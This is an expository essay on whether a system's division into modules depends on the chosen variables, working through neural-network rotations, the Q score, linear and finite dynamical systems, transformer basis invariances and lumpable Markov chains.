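# Does a system have one correct division into modules? How modularity depends on the choice of variables

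## What a module is, and where the choice of variables enters

A module is a part of a system that interacts strongly within itself and weakly with the other parts. The heart and the liver are modules of a body, and subroutines are modules of a well-written program. Biologists, neuroscientists and engineers look for modules because they can study, repair or alter a modular system one piece at a time. Any division into modules begins with a list of quantities that describe the system, and most systems allow more than one list. A system can divide neatly under one list and look thoroughly mixed under another, although the system itself has not changed.

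In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from one time step to the next, on a set of cognitive tasks. They measured how much each neuron's activity varied in each task. In networks of tanh neurons, whose output levels off smoothly at both ends, most neurons took part in most tasks, and they concluded that these networks lacked modular structure. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained networks on 11 of these tasks and reached the opposite conclusion.

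Saha and colleagues chose two tasks that share no computation. In one, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus; in the other, it must report which of two overlapping stimuli is stronger. They tested for double dissociation, in which removing part A harms only task A and removing part B harms only task B. When they assigned neurons to the two tasks and silenced each group in turn, their index of dissociation, which accounts for both selective harm and collateral damage, was 0.00. Searching for a better assignment of neurons raised it to 0.08. They then trained a rotation of the coordinates of the network's state, silenced blocks of the new coordinates at every time step, and got 0.37. A less constrained linear change of coordinates gave 0.47. The network was the same throughout, and they describe its modules as "rotated off the coordinate axes".

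An index of 0.37 does not show a clean split, but an analyst who looked only at neurons would have reported no modules in the tanh network. Networks with softplus neurons, whose output grows without limit on one side, scored 0.59 when the researchers silenced the original neurons and 0.73 after a rotation.

### Variables, bases and partitions

Two neurons, with activations h₁ and h₂, are enough to show the mechanism. The activations are the *variables*, the quantities an analyst uses to describe the system's state. Each state can be plotted as a point, with h₁ on one axis and h₂ on the other. The axes form a *basis*, a set of directions that defines the point's coordinates. This basis is called the *neuron axes* because each coordinate is the activation of one neuron.

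Now turn both axes by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are a scaled sum and a scaled difference:

s = (h₁ + h₂)/√2  and  d = (h₁ − h₂)/√2

This is a *rotation*, a change of basis that keeps all lengths and angles. It loses no information. The state (3, 1) becomes s ≈ 2.83 and d ≈ 1.41, and anyone who has s and d can work back to 3 and 1.

Suppose the next layer uses s for one task and d for another. Silencing the first neuron moves the state from (3, 1) to (0, 1). This lowers s to 0.71 and changes d to −0.71, which disrupts both tasks. Setting s to zero instead moves the state to (1, −1). This changes both neurons but leaves d at 1.41, so the task that uses d is unaffected. The diagonal along which s varies is a *subspace*, the set of all combinations of some chosen directions (here only one). A module can occupy a subspace without having any neuron to itself, as Saha and colleagues describe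 in their larger network.

A *partition* divides the chosen variables, or the set of possible states, into parts. Separating h₁ from h₂ and separating s from d are both partitions, but of different variables. A *coarse-graining* merges many detailed states into fewer. An analyst who records only s treats (3, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 0) as one state. Unlike a rotation, which expresses the whole state in new variables, a coarse-graining discards part of the state, and the analyst again chooses which part.

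### The Q score

To turn "strongly within, weakly between" into a number, an analyst needs a measure of interaction. The usual one comes from the study of networks such as friendships and scientific collaborations. Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, start from a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, and score any division of its nodes into groups by

Q = Σᵢ (eᵢᵢ − aᵢ²)

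Here eᵢᵢ is the fraction of all edges that have both ends in group i, and aᵢ is the fraction of all edge ends that lie in group i. If edges were placed at random without regard to the groups, we would expect a fraction aᵢ² of them to fall inside group i. Q is therefore the fraction of edges that fall within groups minus the fraction expected by chance. The subtraction matters because the plain fraction of within-group edges reaches its highest value, 1, when every node is in a single group, as Clauset, Newman and Moore (2004) point out in *Finding community structure in very large networks*.

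A network of six nodes consists of two triangles, 1-2-3 and 4-5-6, joined by an edge from 3 to 4. It has seven edges and fourteen edge ends.

| Partition | Edges inside groups | Share expected by chance | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} | 6 of 7 | 1/2 | 0.357 |
| {1, 2, 4} and {3, 5, 6} | 2 of 7 | 1/2 | −0.214 |
| all six nodes together | 7 of 7 | 1 | 0 |

The documentation for *modularity* in NetworkX, a widely used Python library, gives the same 0.357 for the split into triangles. Swapping nodes 3 and 4 between the groups makes Q negative. The split into triangles has the highest Q of the 203 possible partitions of the six nodes.

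Even in this small example, the best partition depends on a resolution parameter, which multiplies the chance term. NetworkX describes this parameter as an arbitrary trade-off and sets it to 1 by default. Below 2/7, the best partition puts all six nodes in one module. A high score is also weaker evidence of community structure than it seems, because the search over partitions picks up chance fluctuations. Real networks with community structure typically score between 0.3 and 0.7, according to Newman and Girvan, but *Comparing community structure identification* gives a maximum of 0.208 for a random network of 128 nodes and 1,024 links, which has no communities.

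### The 2022 modularity project

*Selection Theorems* (Callum McDougall, 2022) collects the posts of a small team that tried to make the idea of modularity more rigorous. The team, which included Lucius Bushnaq, began at the 2022 AI Safety Camp with John Wentworth as mentor. Its larger aim was to prove theorems about when evolution or neural network training favours modular designs. Such theorems need a definition of modularity, and the team started with the familiar one, that a system is modular to the extent that it can be described as discrete modules with more communication within them than between them.

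The phrase "a description in terms of" matters because the team held that modularity is a property of a model of the system. The word has no meaning until somebody specifies which things act as the modules. The team took the partition that scores highest on whatever measure is in use as the most natural division.

Newman and Girvan's own examples raise some doubt about that rule. They analysed friendships in a karate club of 34 members that later split in two after a quarrel. One version of their algorithm sorted every member into the faction he or she actually joined, yet a division into four groups had a higher Q. Among 62 dolphins in a New Zealand fjord, a two-way split with a Q of 0.38 matched a separation that a field biologist had observed. Q peaked at 0.52 only after the algorithm split the larger group into four subgroups, which seemed to follow sex and perhaps maternal descent. Both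 levels seem real, so the lower-scoring division may not be a mistake. The 2022 team wanted to allow for such nested modules, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that selects a single division.

The team also thought that Q was the wrong measure for neural networks. An analyst must first choose a procedure for turning the network into a weighted graph, and the team found no procedure uniquely justified. Q can also count connections where no information flows, such as two strong connections that cancel each other out, or large weights attached to a neuron that never activates.

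They wanted a "true name" for modularity instead. The term comes from their mentor Wentworth, whose *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) uses it for a mathematical formulation of a concept that keeps working as intended even when someone optimises hard against it. His example is a device that leaks radio signals. Engineers might make the leak uncorrelated with the device's internal signals, but that is only a stand-in for secrecy, and a clever adversary can still recover information from higher-order statistics. Reducing the mutual information (the number of bits that two signals share) to zero would leave nothing to recover. A true name for modularity would improve on Q in the way that mutual information improves on correlation.

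Mutual information was accordingly the team's first candidate, but on its own it fails. Consider a network that counts ducks and shadows in pictures along two entirely separate tracks. Ducks cast shadows, so the two counts share information although neither track sends anything to the other. The team therefore proposed to intervene: set part B of the network to values that it would not normally take for the given input, and measure how part C responds. Their measure of the information that B passes to C is

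Σ P(b) · P(c | do(B = b)) · log₂ [ P(c | do(B = b)) / P(c) ]

with the sum over all values b and c. The expression "do(B = b)" means that the experimenter forces B to the value b and does not merely wait for it to occur. If a coin flip feeds B, and C copies B, the measure gives 1 bit. If the coin feeds B and C separately, ordinary mutual information is still 1 bit, but forcing B leaves C as it was, and the measure drops to 0.

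To turn this into a modularity score, the team would cut the network in two in every possible way (or in a sample of ways) and compute the information exchanged across each cut. The modules are the two sides of the cut with the least exchange, and the score is the average exchange divided by that minimum. A cut that isolates a single neuron will naturally show little exchange, so the score needs a correction for size, but the team did not know which correction to use. They had no proof that the measure was right and had tried it only on a simple thought experiment with coins.

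Late in the work, the team began to wonder whether groups of neurons were the right candidates for modules at all, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. They considered defining modules as subspaces, which would allow bases other than the neuron axes, but said this thinking was in its infancy.

### What the search leaves fixed

The doubt reflects a limitation of Q that a better search over partitions cannot fix. Suppose the two neurons from the earlier example swap activations at every time step, so that the new h₁ is the old h₂ and the new h₂ is the old h₁. In a graph with the neurons as nodes, the only edge runs between them. Q is −0.5 if they are separated and 0 if they are kept together, so the best partition has no separate modules.

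In the rotated variables, the same rule leaves s unchanged and flips the sign of d. Each variable now depends only on its own past, so the graph has two nodes, each with a loop to itself and no edge to the other. Separating them gives Q = 0.5 (counting the size of each influence and ignoring its sign), the highest value possible for two groups. The search covered every possible partition of both graphs, but s and d are not groupings of h₁ and h₂, so a search over those groupings cannot find them. The information-exchange measure has the same limitation. If the two activations start as independent coin flips, it gives 1 bit from each neuron to the other and 0 bits between s and d.

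Q can be computed only after someone has chosen the nodes, and later work made that choice a separate step. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) first transform each layer's activations into new directions. They drop directions that barely vary or have no effect on the next layer, and align the rest so that each should influence as few directions in the next layer as possible. They then build a graph on the new directions and look for the partition with the highest Q. In a small image classifier, their basis gave sparser interactions than principal components, the directions of greatest variance in the data, but they found no substantial improvement in two language models. Making the choice of variables an explicit step opens it to inspection, but the criterion used to choose them still has to be justified.

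### Relative variables and privileged variables

Modularity depends on the choice of variables. The example of the two neurons that trade activations proves this, because the same rule of motion has no modules in h₁ and h₂ but two perfect ones in s and d. This does not settle whether some variables are *privileged*, meaning that a fact about the system singles them out whatever the analyst prefers.

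Choosing variables for a system is like choosing axes for an ellipse. The equation of an ellipse centred on the origin contains a mixed term in x and y for most choices of perpendicular axes, but the term vanishes when the axes lie along the ellipse's longest and shortest diameters. Whether the term appears therefore depends on the axes, although the ellipse itself determines which axes remove it. For a circle, every pair of perpendicular axes works equally well. Similarly, a system with modules could have one special choice of variables that separates them, or many equally good ones.

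Variables might count as privileged for any of four reasons. The substrate and its training may single them out, as could happen in a network that applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. They may be the unique optimum of a stated criterion, so that everyone who accepts the criterion must choose the same variables. Independent systems or observers may agree on them without having copied one another. Or they may allow an intervention on one part to change one function without affecting the rest, which Saha and colleagues tested by silencing subspaces of the tanh network.

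## Small systems that are modular in one description and mixed in another

The two neurons that trade activations are an extreme case, because each one's next value comes entirely from the other. In most systems a variable depends partly on its own past and partly on the other variables. Suppose x and y follow the rule

x′ = 0.5x + 0.3y  and  y′ = 0.3x + 0.5y

where a prime marks the value at the next time step. As a matrix, the rule is [[0.5, 0.3], [0.3, 0.5]]. The two cross-terms carry 0.6 of the total weight of 1.6, or 37.5%, so an analyst who works in x and y would call the system fairly mixed.

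Adding the two equations gives x′ + y′ = 0.8(x + y), and subtracting them gives x′ − y′ = 0.2(x − y). The sum keeps 80% of its value at each step whatever the difference is, and the difference keeps 20% whatever the sum is. From a start at x = 4 and y = 0, the first steps are:

| Step | x | y | x + y | x − y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 1.2 | 2.56 | 0.16 |

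In the x and y columns, y rises from 0 to 1.2 while x falls, which looks like one variable feeding the other. The last two columns show only two separate decays.

The construction also works in reverse. If two independent variables keep 80% and 20% of their values, turning the axes by an angle φ produces cross-terms that each have size 0.3 × sin 2φ, where 0.3 is half the gap between 0.8 and 0.2. The cross-terms' share of the weight is zero at 0 degrees, 23% at 15 degrees and 37.5% at 45 degrees. An analyst can get any share in that range by choosing the axes. The Q score also changes, from 0.125 for the split between x and y to 0.32 for the split between sum and difference. It stays below the 0.5 of the earlier example because the sum's link to its own past has four times the weight of the difference's.

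### Which linear systems separate

The sum and the difference work because the matrix only stretches or shrinks along those two diagonals. A direction with this property is an *eigenvector*, and its stretching factor is the *eigenvalue*. Suppose a system with n variables has n eigenvectors, none of which is a combination of the others. Put them side by side as the columns of a matrix P. The rule A then equals PDP⁻¹, where D is a matrix with the eigenvalues on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the new variables z = P⁻¹x, the rule becomes

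z′ = P⁻¹Ax = P⁻¹APz = Dz

and every new variable evolves on its own. Mathematicians call such a matrix diagonalisable. A matrix with randomly chosen entries almost certainly is, provided that we allow complex numbers. Most linear systems are therefore perfectly modular in some set of variables, so the discovery that a particular one separates reveals little about it.

The eigenvalues also determine how many ways there are to separate the system. If they all differ, the separating directions are unique apart from their order and scale, like the axes of an ellipse. If x and y both keep 80% of their values and do not interact, any two different directions separate the system, much as any diameter of a circle can serve as an axis.

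In the first example, the separating directions are perpendicular, so a rotation finds them. Other systems need slanted axes. Take

x′ = 0.8x + 0.6y  and  y′ = 0.2y

where y drives x and x has no effect on y. The variables x + y and y evolve independently, with factors 0.8 and 0.2, but the directions along which they vary meet at 45 degrees. No rotation removes the interaction.

Neuroscientists face this choice when they look for chains of influence among neurons. *Extracting functionally feedforward networks from a population of spiking neurons* uses the Schur decomposition, which allows only perpendicular directions and produces a triangular matrix. In such a matrix, influence between different directions runs one way. The strength of the feedforward chain is the share of the total squared weights that lies off the diagonal. For the matrix above, this is 0.36 out of 1.04, or 35%. In slanted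 eigenvector coordinates it is zero, so a researcher using them would miss the chain.

The slanted variables make prediction simple, since each needs only its own past. But they hide the fact that x can grow while both of them decay. From a start at x = 0 and y = 1, x jumps to 0.6, because x is the difference between the slanted variables, which cancel at the start but not afterwards. An analyst who cares about how large the activity becomes therefore has reason to keep the axes perpendicular.

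Some linear systems do not separate even with slanted axes. In the rule

x′ = 0.8x + 0.3y  and  y′ = 0.8y

the eigenvalue 0.8 occurs twice but there is only one direction of eigenvectors. If some change of variables did separate the system, both new variables would have the factor 0.8. The rule would then multiply every state by 0.8, and it would do so in every set of variables, including x and y, where it plainly does not. The size of the link is a matter of units, because measuring y in units a hundred times smaller turns 0.3 into 0.003. Its presence is not.

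Oscillating systems are another kind of exception. The matrix [[0.6, −0.6], [0.6, 0.6]] rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it at each step. The rotation changes every real direction, so no single real variable can depend only on its own past. The eigenvalues are the complex pair 0.6 ± 0.6i. Complex variables separate the rule, but for a real state each is the complex conjugate of the other, so they are not two independent parts. The smallest module is therefore a two-dimensional block.

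Two identical pendulums joined by a spring disturb each other, but the sum of their positions oscillates as if there were no spring, and the difference oscillates independently at a faster rate. Each of these motions needs two variables, a position and a velocity. The four-dimensional system therefore splits into two modules of two variables each, one for the sum and one for the difference, rather than one for each pendulum.

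### Four states written as two bits

In a system with only a few states, we can check every description. Four states can be written as two bits, a and b: 00, 01, 10 and 11. We can define a third bit, c = a XOR b, which is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they match. Any two of the three bits identify the state, so an analyst can use (a, b), (a, c) or (b, c). Each pair gives a factorisation of the set of states. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021), which bases its theory of time on factorisations, lists these three and the trivial one that leaves the set whole. There are 24 ways to label four states with two bits, but they reduce to these three pairs if we ignore the order of the bits and the swapping of 0 with 1.

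A rule splits under a pair of bits if the next value of each bit depends on that bit alone. Three rules serve as examples. The first does nothing, the second resets a to 0 and keeps b, and the third steps through the cycle 00 → 01 → 10 → 11 → 00.

| Rule | In (a, b) | In (a, c) | In (b, c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | a′ = a, b′ = b | a′ = a, c′ = c | b′ = b, c′ = c |
| Reset a, keep b | a′ = 0, b′ = b | a′ = 0, c′ = a XOR c | b′ = b, c′ = b |
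| Four-step cycle | a′ = a XOR b, b′ = NOT b | a′ = c, c′ = NOT a | b′ = NOT b, c′ = NOT (b XOR c) |

Doing nothing splits under all three pairs. Resetting a splits only under (a, b), because c is a comparison between a and b and changes when a does. The cycle splits under none of them.

The cycle can never be split into two bits that evolve independently. A bit that evolves alone can only keep its value, flip, become 0 or become 1. Becoming 0 or becoming 1 would merge states, which the cycle never does, so each bit must either always keep its value or always flip. Two such bits are back at their starting values after two steps, but the cycle takes four steps to return to its start.

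Naquin and Gadouleau (2022) use a general version of this argument in *Factorisation in the semiring of finite dynamical systems*. When cycles of lengths m and n run side by side, the joint system consists of one or more cycles, each as long as the least common multiple of m and n. Two two-step cycles give two cycles of length two rather than one of length four. A two-step cycle and a three-step cycle give a single six-step cycle, so a six-state system that runs through all its states in turn can be split into a two-state part and a three-state part.

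The cycle looks very different depending on which two bits describe it. In (a, b) it is a binary counter: b flips at every step and affects a, but a has no effect on b. In (a, c) each bit's next value depends entirely on the other bit. When a and b start as independent coin flips, the 2022 team's information-exchange measure gives 1 bit in each direction between a and c. Between a and b it gives 0 bits in each direction even though b affects a, so a score of zero does not prove that a system splits into separate modules. The measure misses this influence because b decides only whether a flips, and a random bit is just as random after a flip.

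Any such score depends on which pair of bits we use, but the number of pairs that split the rule is the same whichever pair we start from. An analyst who starts from (a, c) can compute b as a XOR c, try all three pairs and get the same count as an analyst who starts from (a, b). Relabelling the states turns each split into a corresponding split and creates no new ones. The existence and number of splits are therefore invariant, provided that both analysts allow the same class of changes of variables. This condition matters for the system with slanted axes, because it separates if we allow every linear change of variables but not if we allow only rotations.

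Of the 256 possible rules for four states, 8 split under all three pairs, 0 under exactly two, 24 under exactly one, and 224 under none. Naquin and Gadouleau report from earlier work that the proportion of finite systems that factorise approaches zero as the number of states grows. Most linear systems, by contrast, separate completely, so a split is much stronger evidence of special structure in a finite system than in a linear one.

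A system that splits into parts may still have no unique list of them. Take the rule that flips both a and b. In (a, b) it consists of two flipping bits. In (a, c) it consists of one flipping bit and one that never changes, because c records whether a and b match, and flipping both doesn't affect that. The two descriptions give different kinds of parts, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either. Naquin and Gadouleau note that finite systems, unlike whole numbers, can have more than one factorisation into irreducible parts.

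Checking every description becomes impractical as the number of states grows. By Garrabrant's count, a set of 8 states has 1,681 factorisations and a set of 16 has about 182 billion. A set with a prime number of states has only the trivial factorisation, so a five-state system cannot be divided into modules this way.

### Re-encoding a machine to remove its feedback

*Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (Hanson and Walker, 2019) uses this dependence on labels to argue against Integrated Information Theory. The theory gives a system a number, Φ, for how far its dynamics resist division into parts, and takes Φ to measure consciousness. Without feedback between components, Φ is zero. The paper's smallest example has the rule a′ = a AND b, b′ = a OR b. Each bit affects the other, and Φ is above zero in every state. If we keep b and replace a with c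 = a XOR b, the same machine follows c′ = c, b′ = b OR c. Here c affects b but b does not affect c, so Φ is zero. The bits are still not independent, because the machine has three states that never change, and two independent bits can have only 0, 1, 2 or 4 such states.

Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, compared two three-bit labellings of the eight states of an electronic tollbooth that counts eight coins. A random labelling produced feedback and a positive Φ, while a carefully chosen one produced neither. They argue that a measure of consciousness should not change under such relabelling. A defender of integrated information theory can reply that the two labellings require different circuits, and that the theory is about circuits. Hanson and Walker recognise this position but object that no test could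 establish it. Their method cannot remove feedback from every eight-state machine, because some need it under every three-bit labelling, which makes feedback a property of the computation itself in those machines.

### Changes of basis that preserve a network's function

A change of basis inside a neural network preserves the network's function only if a change to the neighbouring weights cancels it. Which changes can be cancelled depends on what lies between the weights that produce a vector and the weights that take it as input.

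In a network with two linear layers and no nonlinearity between them, the first layer computes h = W₁x and the second computes y = W₂h. For any invertible matrix M, we can replace W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹. This changes the hidden variables from h to Mh but leaves the output the same, because W₂M⁻¹MW₁x = W₂W₁x. We can therefore use any invertible linear transformation of h as the hidden variables.

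Changing the basis used to describe a network's hidden layer can change which units appear to be connected. Suppose a network computes y₁ = 2x₁ and y₂ = 3x₂, but its two hidden units store the scaled sum and difference of x₁ and x₂. There are then eight connections, because both inputs connect to both hidden units and both hidden units connect to both outputs. A 45-degree change of the hidden basis leaves only four, which form one path from x₁ to y₁ and a separate path from x₂ to y₂. The network computes the same function in both bases, so the function gives no reason to prefer either description.

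Language models usually normalise vectors between the writing and reading weights. Root-mean-square normalisation (RMSNorm) divides a vector by the root-mean-square of its coordinates, which is proportional to its length. A rotation Q preserves length, so rotating before normalising gives the same result as rotating afterwards. Stretching one axis changes the length by an amount that depends on the vector. For example, doubling the first coordinate makes (1, 0) twice as long but leaves (0, 1) unchanged. No fixed matrix after the normalisation can therefore undo the stretch for every input. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model (2024)* likewise narrows the allowed transformations from general invertible matrices to rotations when normalisation is included.

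Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, extended this argument to an entire transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer carries a vector called the residual stream from block to block, and each block adds its output to the stream. Leaving normalisation aside, a block computes

F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x)

where σ is the nonlinear part. To rotate the stream by Q, replace W_in with W_in Qᵀ and W_out with QW_out, where Qᵀ is the rotation that undoes Q. The block now receives Qx. Since QᵀQ is the identity, σ gets the same numbers as before, and the block returns QF(x). The stream becomes Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x)), the rotated version of the old stream. If we also rotate the vectors that enter the first block and undo the rotation in the final output matrix, the whole model gives the same outputs as before.

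This invariance has practical uses. Ashkboos and colleagues rotated trained models to align the stream's coordinates with its directions of greatest variance, then deleted the coordinates that varied least. They removed up to 25% of the parameters of LLAMA-2 70B and OPT 66B while keeping 99% of their performance on tasks without further training. The rotation alone doesn't change a model's output, so the loss came from the deletions. *QuaRot (2024)* used rotations to remove unusually large activation values so that models could run on 4-bit numbers.

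Two details of normalisation do single out particular directions. RMSNorm usually includes a learned scale for each coordinate, which does not commute with a rotation, but engineers can move these scales into the next weight matrix. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. For two neurons in the state (3, 1), this leaves (1, −1), which sets s to zero and keeps d. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models (2026)* explains, this step distinguishes the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues moved the subtraction into the neighbouring weights, after which any rotation is possible.

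An analyst who computes a modularity score from individual coordinates of the residual stream can therefore change the score by choosing different coordinates, without changing any of the model's outputs. Trained transformers treat some coordinates differently from others, but they could compute the same function without doing so.

A ReLU layer is much more restrictive. ReLU replaces each negative activation with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and it does not commute with the 45-degree change of basis to s and d. For the activations (1, −1), applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the change of basis turns into (0.71, 0.71). Changing basis first gives (0, 1.41), which ReLU leaves unchanged.

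Adjusting the next layer's weights cannot fix this. ReLU maps both (1, −1) and (1, 0) to (1, 0). If we change the basis first, ReLU gives (0, 1.41) and (0.71, 0.71) for the same two inputs. A matrix that converted the first pair of outputs into the second would have to send (1, 0) to two different vectors.

The kinks in ReLU's output determine which changes of coordinates are allowed. The output has a kink wherever a coordinate passes through zero, and nowhere else. If a new coordinate combined two old ones, applying ReLU to it would put a kink along a slanted line, where no matrix applied after the original ReLU could create one. Each new coordinate must therefore be a multiple of one old coordinate. The multiple must be positive, because a negative one would keep values that the original ReLU sets to zero. The only allowed changes are reordering the neurons and rescaling each one by a positive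 factor.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out these sets for several nonlinear functions:

| Between the writing and reading weights | Changes of basis that later weights can cancel |
|---|---|
| Nothing | any invertible map |
| RMSNorm, with its scales moved into the weights | rotations, with uniform rescaling |
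| ReLU | reordering and positive rescaling |
| Sigmoid (a smooth step from 0 to 1) | reordering only |

The RMSNorm row follows from the argument about length, and the other rows come from their list. They also tested the ReLU case on a five-layer image classifier. They applied a random change of basis just before a ReLU layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers. Random rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than random reorderings with positive rescaling did.

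ReLU thus gives the neuron axes a special status that the axes of a linear channel lack, but modules need not consist of whole neurons. An analyst can still describe a ReLU layer by s and d without changing the network. When both neurons are positive, ReLU does nothing, and s and d pass through separately. They mix when one neuron is negative. In the state (1, −1), for example, ReLU raises s from 0 to 0.71 and lowers d from 1.41 to 0.71. The tanh function is also close to linear for small activations, so a tanh network could have rotated modules of the kind that Saha and colleagues looked for.

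## Different coarse-grainings of the same dynamics

Coarse-graining discards part of a system's state that may affect what happens next, so an analyst who merges states needs to check that the merged description still supports predictions.

This check is easiest to define for a *Markov chain*, a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Divide the states into blocks. The chain is *lumpable* under this division if, for any two blocks A and B, every state in A has the same total probability of moving into B at the next step. For any two states i and j in A, this means

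Σ P(i → k) = Σ P(j → k)

where both sums run over the states k in B. The blocks then form a smaller Markov chain, wherever the system starts. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, call this strong lumpability, to distinguish it from weak lumpability, which holds only for particular starting conditions.

Lumpability is a natural first test because it makes a coarse-graining closed. If it fails, two states that have been merged can have different probabilities of moving to other merged states, and only the discarded detail explains the difference. Relabeling the states does not change which divisions are lumpable, just as it does not change the splits of a deterministic rule.

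### Two bits and their XOR

Suppose two bits flip independently at each step, a with probability 0.1 and b with probability 0.3. From any of the four states, the next step changes neither bit with probability 0.63, only a with probability 0.07, only b with 0.27, and both with 0.03.

Recording only a gives a closed description, because a flips with probability 0.1 whatever b is. Recording only b also gives a closed description, as does recording only c = a XOR b. The bit c changes when exactly one of a and b flips, which has probability 0.07 + 0.27 = 0.34 from every state.

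Closure rules out most alternatives. For example, a description that records only whether both bits are 1 is not closed, because when they are not, the probability that both will be 1 at the next step is 0.03 from 00, 0.07 from 01 and 0.27 from 10. Of the 15 ways to divide the four states into blocks, only five are lumpable: the full description, the one that merges everything, and the three that keep a, b or c. Since the last three are all closed, closure gives no reason to prefer a or b to c.

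Independence does. If two bits evolve independently, the probability that both flip is the product of their separate probabilities.

| Pair | Probability that both flip | Product of the separate probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| a and c | 0.07 | 0.034 |
| b and c | 0.27 | 0.102 |

Only the pair a and b passes. Once chance is involved, it is no longer enough that each bit's next value depends only on that bit's present value. The pair a and c meets this condition, but a single random flip of a can change both bits.

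The test does not always single out one pair. Suppose b flips with probability 0.5, so that its value is a fresh coin toss at every step. Then c also flips with probability 0.5, and a and c flip together with probability 0.05, the product of their separate flip probabilities. The pair (a, c) therefore also passes the test. In general, (a, b) is the only pair that passes unless a or b flips with probability 0, 0.5 or 1. The test also applies only to pairs, so it does not help an analyst choose a single bit to keep.

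### Fast and slow changes

Closure doesn't measure how quickly a description stops being informative. For example, a chain might have two blocks, A (states 1 and 2) and B (states 3 and 4). At each step, the chain moves to the other state in its block with probability 0.4. The only moves between blocks are from state 1 to state 3 and from state 3 to state 1, each with probability 0.02.

The division into A and B is not quite lumpable, because the probability of leaving A is 0.02 from state 1 and zero from state 2. But the chain soon spends about half its time in each state of a block, so its average chance of leaving is close to 0.01 per step. A two-state chain that switches blocks with probability 0.01 is a good approximation. Ten steps after starting in state 1, the original chain is in A with probability 0.90, and the two-state chain gives 0.91.

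The division into {1, 3} and {2, 4} is exactly lumpable, since the probability of moving from one block to the other is 0.4 from every state. But after ten steps, the probability of being in {1, 3} is 0.50 whether the system starts in state 1 or state 2. An analyst who insisted on exact closure would choose this division, although it is useless for predicting more than a few steps ahead.

Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, studied systems of the first kind, which they called nearly decomposable. The matrix of such a system has blocks along its diagonal, and every entry outside them is close to zero. They showed that a set of independent subsystems, one for each block, approximates the system's short-run behavior, and that an aggregate system with one variable for each block approximates its long-run behavior. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely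 Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, worked out how the accuracy of this approximation depends on the strongest coupling between blocks and on the structure inside them.

The chain's eigenvalues, 1, 0.98, 0.20 and 0.18, show the two time scales. The first corresponds to the long-run equilibrium. The second corresponds to the difference between A and B, which takes about 35 steps to halve. The patterns corresponding to the last two almost disappear within three or four steps. Relabelling the states does not change the eigenvalues, so the gap between 0.98 and 0.20 is a property of the system and a reason to keep A and B. Not every system has such a gap. If the eigenvalues are evenly spread, time scales give no reason to prefer a particular division. If there are several gaps, they support several nested divisions, and the choice among them depends on the analyst's time horizon.

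### Dynamical independence

Exact closure is rare in systems with many interacting parts, so researchers need a measure of how far a coarse-graining falls short of it. Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, compare two predictions of a coarse-grained variable Y. The first uses only Y's own past, and the second also uses the past of the detailed system X. The difference is

T(X → Y) = H(Yₜ | past of Y) − H(Yₜ | past of X and Y)

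where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and the vertical bar means "given". This quantity is called the transfer entropy. If it is zero, knowing the detailed state adds nothing to the prediction, and Barnett and Seth call Y dynamically independent of X. Their example is a galaxy. The average position and total momentum of its stars can be predicted without tracking any single star, but an arbitrary summary of the stars' positions almost certainly cannot.

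Dynamical independence is a form of closure, despite its name. It is a relation between a summary and the full system, and does not require two modules to be independent of each other. In the two-bit chain, a, b and c all have a transfer entropy of zero.

The measure has an advantage over Q because an invertible change of variables in X or in Y does not change T. Two analysts using different coordinates will therefore agree on how closed a given summary is, but they still have to agree on which summaries to consider. For linear systems, Barnett and Seth consider only linear summaries.

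For each number of dimensions, Barnett and Seth's method selects the summaries with the smallest T. The best summary is often not unique. In linear systems whose next state depends only on the present one, they expect perfectly independent summaries at every scale, although some may need complex numbers. If such a system has ten variables and ten different real eigenvalues, any five of its ten separating variables make a closed five-dimensional summary, so there are 252 such summaries. If the next state also depends directly on earlier states, there is usually no perfect summary, and the analyst must look for the least dependent one. In their simulations, this search found several local minima. They accept this because they want a portrait of the system at all scales and regard the local minima as part of it.

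A summary with several variables can also be closed when none of its variables is closed alone. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) raised this possibility for an earlier version of the measure. The rotating system with matrix [[0.6, −0.6], [0.6, 0.6]] and noise added to each variable is an example. Together the two variables are closed, but predicting either one well requires information about the other. A search that tests one variable at a time would miss this module.

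### Closure and software

Rosas and colleagues compare levels of a system to software. The result of adding two numbers on a computer depends on the numbers, and the details of the transistors make no difference. They express this kind of self-containment as *information closure*. If Z is a coarse-graining of X, then Z is closed when

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

for a future of any length, where I is mutual information. They also define *causal closure*, which compares two ways of grouping past histories. One puts together the histories of Z that lead to the same forecast for Z, and the other does the same for the histories of X. Z is causally closed if the two groupings match, so that every difference that matters for Z's future is visible in Z. They prove that the two kinds of closure are equivalent.

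Their framework does not select one closed coarse-graining over the others. The closed coarse-grainings form a *lattice*, an arrangement in which some are coarser versions of others and any two have a closest common refinement and a closest common coarsening. In the two-bit chain, the full description is at the bottom and the description that merges everything is at the top. The descriptions by a, b and c lie between them, and none of the three is a coarser version of another.

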